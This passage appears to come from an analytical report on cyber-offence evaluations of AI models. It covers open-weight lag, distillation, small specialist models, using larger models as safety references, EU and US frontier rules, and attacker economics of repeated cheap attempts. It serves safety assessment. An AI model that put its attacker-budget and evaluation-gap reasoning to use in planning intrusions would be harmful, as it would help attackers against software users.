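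On the range, K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI measured for Opus 4.6, a model from February. But K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten runs and averaged about 15 steps in the other nine. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary, partly because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

Even if the allegation is true, these results don't establish that distillation transfers skill at the early stages of an attack but not the later ones. Opus 4.7 didn't complete any exploits on ExploitBench either, so an Opus teacher might have had little skill at the later stages to pass on. Fable 5 wouldn't necessarily have been a better teacher, because its safeguards send most risky cyber requests to Opus 4.8. To test whether distillation works this way, researchers would need a teacher that completes many exploits and a student whose training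 they know in full.

K3 would also have been a poor guide to Anthropic's best model, Mythos. Someone who took K3 for a close copy might have wrongly concluded from its 0 out of 41 that Mythos couldn't write a complete browser exploit.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI has measured the distance between open and closed models in months. It finds the closed model whose score an open one matches, then compares their release dates:

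lag = (release date of the open model) − (release date of the closed model it matches)

In July 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten runs per model on The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
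| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 fits this estimate, but V4-Pro did worse on the range than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best model at the time.

Both open models did relatively worse on the range than on the narrow tasks. Anthropic alleges that the developers of both models distilled Claude, and distillation could explain the gap if long chains of action are harder to copy. Slightly lower reliability at each step could also explain it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, but AISI notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked a cyber skill or lost track of a long plan.

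AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Attackers can make that effort, and they can afford more attempts with an open model. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. For an attacker with a fixed budget, an open model can therefore be closer to the best closed one than its lag suggests, if it can solve the task at all and the attacker can retry.

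A stable lag would let outsiders estimate a restricted model's ability from an open one. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI found, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. But this estimate assumes steady progress, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that, on average, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had by then nearly completed The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 completed about a third of the steps.

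By December, less than six months after Mythos 5 was released, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it on at least some tests, so the jump in closed models didn't leave open models permanently behind. But GPT-6 Astra had by then overtaken Mythos 5, which was no longer the best closed model.

### A small specialist

All these comparisons involve general-purpose models. Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, released in July 2026, shows why a specialised model can outperform larger ones. It has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time. Microsoft adapted it from a small programming model to find, check and repair software flaws within MDASH, a system that scans code with several models.

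When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with the specialist, the system's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4% to 95.95%, so the small model was evidently more useful in that system than the ones it replaced. Mythos Preview, a far more capable general model, scored 83.1% on the same benchmark.

MDASH is a whole system, and the remaining 20% of its models may have handled the hardest cases, so this isn't a comparison between two models. The score is also slightly above Epoch AI's estimated ceiling of 95% for CyberGym, so either that estimate is too low or Microsoft graded more leniently.

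MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 31.4% on CVE-Bench when run on its own with a simple scaffold. It scored zero in all three ExploitGym categories, far behind Mythos Preview. Some of its failures may have been refusals, because Microsoft trained it to do defensive work and not offensive work, and ran the benchmarks on the release version, which includes that training.

The specialist's results would be a misleading guide to a larger Microsoft model. Its CyberGym score might overstate the larger model's skill at reproducing flaws, because it reflects special training and a system of several models. Microsoft had also trained the specialist to avoid exploiting flaws, so its ExploitGym score might understate the larger model's skill at that. A small general-purpose model from the same family, tested alone and without safeguards, would give a more reliable lower bound on the larger model's abilities.

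## Letting a larger model's test results stand for a smaller one

A small model's success gives a rough minimum for what its larger relatives can do. Developers also reason that if testers have found a larger model's risk acceptable, and a smaller model can do less, then the smaller model's risk should be acceptable too and they can skip some tests on it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar approach for deciding which models need close study. A developer would first look at how much computation went into training, then benchmark the new model against a "reference model" to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

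The argument only works if this holds for every dangerous task:

smaller model's success rate ≤ larger model's success rate

A smaller model's lower average score isn't enough to let a larger model's test results stand for it. Suppose the larger model succeeds at 60% of discovery tasks and 60% of exploitation tasks, while the smaller one succeeds at 20% and 80%. The smaller model has the lower average (50% against 60%), but an attacker who already has a list of flaws would prefer it because it is better at exploiting them.

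The two models also need similar safeguards and users. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders, so a judgement that this release was acceptable is weak evidence that it would be acceptable to let anyone download a weaker model.

### What developers test

Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, belongs to Anthropic's small, fast class of models. Its *System Card* (2025) says that Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability, so the company ran only "a subset" of its cyber tests. The one result it reports is that Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 Cybench puzzles, while the larger Sonnet 4 solved 22. A puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

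These totals don't show whether the 15 puzzles Haiku 4.5 solved were among the 22 that Sonnet 4 solved. Sonnet 4 failed ten, so Haiku 4.5 could have solved up to ten that the larger model couldn't. That is unlikely, since the same puzzles tend to be hard for both, but a list of the puzzles each model solved would have shown whether it happened.

Anthropic ran no trials with human participants, and it didn't arrange the usual government testing before release because Haiku 4.5 "is not considered a frontier model". In biology, where the policy did set a threshold, Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five tests but beat it on one virology test, by 0.76 to 0.60. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't need stronger safeguards by judging the results as a whole, which is a weaker standard than requiring it to be no better than Sonnet 4 at any task.

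OpenAI did more cyber testing on GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it ran all three of its usual cyber tests, at a higher reasoning effort than customers would get. On its simulated networks, GPT-5.5 Instant completed 10 of 13 scenarios, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for the full GPT-5.5. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as "High" in cyber capability, so it gave GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating, the first for an Instant model, and this led to more safeguards.

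The scenario results also directly test the assumption. GPT-5.5 Instant passed nothing that the full GPT-5.5 failed, so the larger model's results were a valid upper limit on this test. GPT-5.3 Codex would have been a worse reference, because it and GPT-5.5 Instant each completed 10 scenarios but each passed one that the other failed. OpenAI did skip its tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant, reasoning that the full model was more capable.

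Anthropic's practice had changed by June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports four cyber tests, with safeguards off.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 |
| OSS-Fuzz, trials with at least a crash | 31.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, highest grade in any trial | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
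| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% | 78.1% | – |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 88.4% |

Anthropic used these results to choose Sonnet 5's safeguards, which are similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In other areas it relied more on the larger models. It dropped the biology tests that need human participants because Sonnet 5 "does not push the capability frontier". For the risk that AI could automate AI research, it wrote that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case for Sonnet 5". The automated results support using Mythos 5 as the reference, because Sonnet 5 scored lower on all of them. Opus 4.7 wouldn't have worked as the reference, because it scored 70.4% on a compiler-writing task and Sonnet 5 scored 76.1%.

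### Smaller models that scored higher

The table contains one case of a smaller model beating a larger one. On two OSS-Fuzz targets, Sonnet 5 reached a grade of 0.8, while Opus 4.8 never got above 0.6. This may be luck, because a model with the same true rate as Sonnet 5 would have about a 14% chance of never reaching 0.8 in about 830 starting points.

In other cases, a smaller model more clearly outscored a larger one. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better on CyberGym than Opus 4, which belongs to a larger class of model. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives Cybench scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 89% for Opus 4.5. In all three cases the smaller model was newer, so size is a safer guide within a generation than across generations. Special training can also reverse the order, as it did for Microsoft's small security model on CyberGym.

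Claude Opus 5 shows why an overall ranking can mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model bases its risk assessment on the judgement that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on some evaluations, though weaker at cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Even within cyber offence, Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

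### The European rule

The European Union allows this kind of inference in its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they can do less for a "similarly safe or safer model". They needn't bring in independent outside evaluators for the risk in question, and if the model qualifies they needn't publish a summary of its safety report.

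To use the exemption, the developer first needs a "safe reference model". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this model must either have already been on the market when the code came out or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which usually means choosing one of its own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

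The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

- **Scenarios:** it can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- **Scores:** results on suitable "light-weight benchmarks", for general ability and for the specific risk, are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's.
- **Other differences:** it knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

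It must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information.

The word "all" makes this stricter than a judgement about overall capability. With Sonnet 4 as its reference, Haiku 4.5 would seem to fail the score condition for biological risk because of the virology test. But the code lets developers disregard "minor increases" that don't materially raise the risk, and it doesn't put a number on "minor", "material" or "negligible". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

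The comparison also depends heavily on which benchmarks the developer runs. Sonnet 5 looks weaker than Sonnet 4.6 on CyberGym, so a developer that ran only that test could have concluded that Sonnet 5 needed no new outside testing. The other three tests in the table suggest that it is somewhat stronger. Light benchmarks are also the most likely to miss skill at long attacks, where the largest differences between models have appeared.

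The code seems to prevent a long chain of small increases. A model that has skipped parts of the full assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, unless it predates the code. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing tests. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks the best models can do doubles every 4.7 months, so it would more than double in that period.

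### Distilled models in American law

Neither New York's nor California's frontier-model law, as finally enacted, mentions distillation in its definition of a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act originally did. The version signed in December 2025 also covered a model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million (DLA Piper, 2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that this version defined distillation as a supervised technique for training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A model distilled for less, or with only some of the larger model's capabilities, might therefore not have been covered.

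The legislature then replaced the text. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. The governor signed this amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the final version follows California's law in which models it covers. That law, SB 53, sets the same threshold, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

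Both laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a frontier model that its own developer fine-tunes is still a frontier model. But if a new, small model learns from a frontier model's answers, neither definition explicitly includes the computation used to train the frontier model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. A small model with 30 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^24, roughly a twenty-eighth of the threshold. It would probably fall outside both laws however much it had learned from the larger model.

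California's legislature anticipated part of this problem in SB 53, which states that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. From 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year.

For models that the laws cover, large developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments that their own safety frameworks require. How far a larger model's results can stand in for a smaller one's therefore depends largely on the developer's framework. However, the laws exclude harm from information only if that information is also publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use the exclusion just because a smaller AI model gives the same answer.

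### Changes after release

A comparison made before release can go out of date, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance. OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant that fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out abilities its tests missed. Such methods greatly improved the open-weight Qwen model described earlier, but barely improved gpt-oss.

The same improvements are often available for the larger model, so the smaller one may never overtake it. But the smaller model can still exceed the capability that testers originally accepted. Suppose the larger model scored 40% when testers judged it acceptable, and the smaller one scored 25%. A new scaffold then adds 20 points to both. The smaller model's 45% is still below the larger model's 60%, but it is now above the 40% that testers accepted. Developers therefore need to retest both models and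 reassess whether the risk is acceptable.

With an open-weight model, a retest comes too late to add safeguards to the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Even without any improvement, a smaller model can be more useful to an attacker because it is cheap. Suppose each attempt with it costs one twentieth as much as an attempt with the larger model, and succeeds 5% of the time. For the price of one attempt by the larger model, the attacker gets 20 attempts:

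chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the larger model succeeds in fewer than 64% of its attempts, the small one is better value for money, even though each of its attempts is far less likely to succeed. The next table shows how often the small model must succeed to match the larger one at equal cost.

| Larger model's success per attempt | Success per attempt the smaller model needs |
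|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 20.6% |

A price ratio of 20 is realistic for some pairs of models, such as Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose costs per task differed about 45-fold in the AI Security Institute's comparison. The ratio must compare prices per attempt, because a small model may use more tokens than a large one on the same task. Some price gaps are much narrower. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as close to Opus 4.8 in general performance "but at lower prices", yet Sonnet 5 scored zero on Firefox exploits.

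A model that never succeeds in testing may still succeed if an attacker tries repeatedly. Sonnet 5 produced no working Firefox exploit in 250 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 21% of the time, more often than a single attempt by Opus 4.8 (8.8%). There is no evidence that Sonnet 5's true rate is that high, but a developer would need far more than 250 trials to rule it out.

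The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model has the same chance of success on every task. A model with a 20% chance on a quarter of the tasks and no chance on the others also averages 5% per attempt, but with 20 attempts per task it would solve only about 25% of them. Small models often repeat the same mistake, as the false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD code showed, so the real gain from repeated attempts will usually be smaller than the formula gives.

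The attacker also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose the check accepts every real success but also 10% of the failures, and the attacker uses the first result that passes. The attacker's chance of ending up with a real success is then only about 33%, compared with 64% with a perfect check. Repeated attempts help most with exploits, which are fairly easy to check on a private copy of the software. They help much less with suspected flaws that someone has to read and judge, or on a live network where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

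The European score condition does not account for price. A developer could meet it with a model that scores lower on every benchmark, even though an attacker with a fixed budget would achieve more with that model than with the reference. To check for this, testers can compare the models at equal spending as well as at equal numbers of attempts, and report each task's success rate at several budgets.
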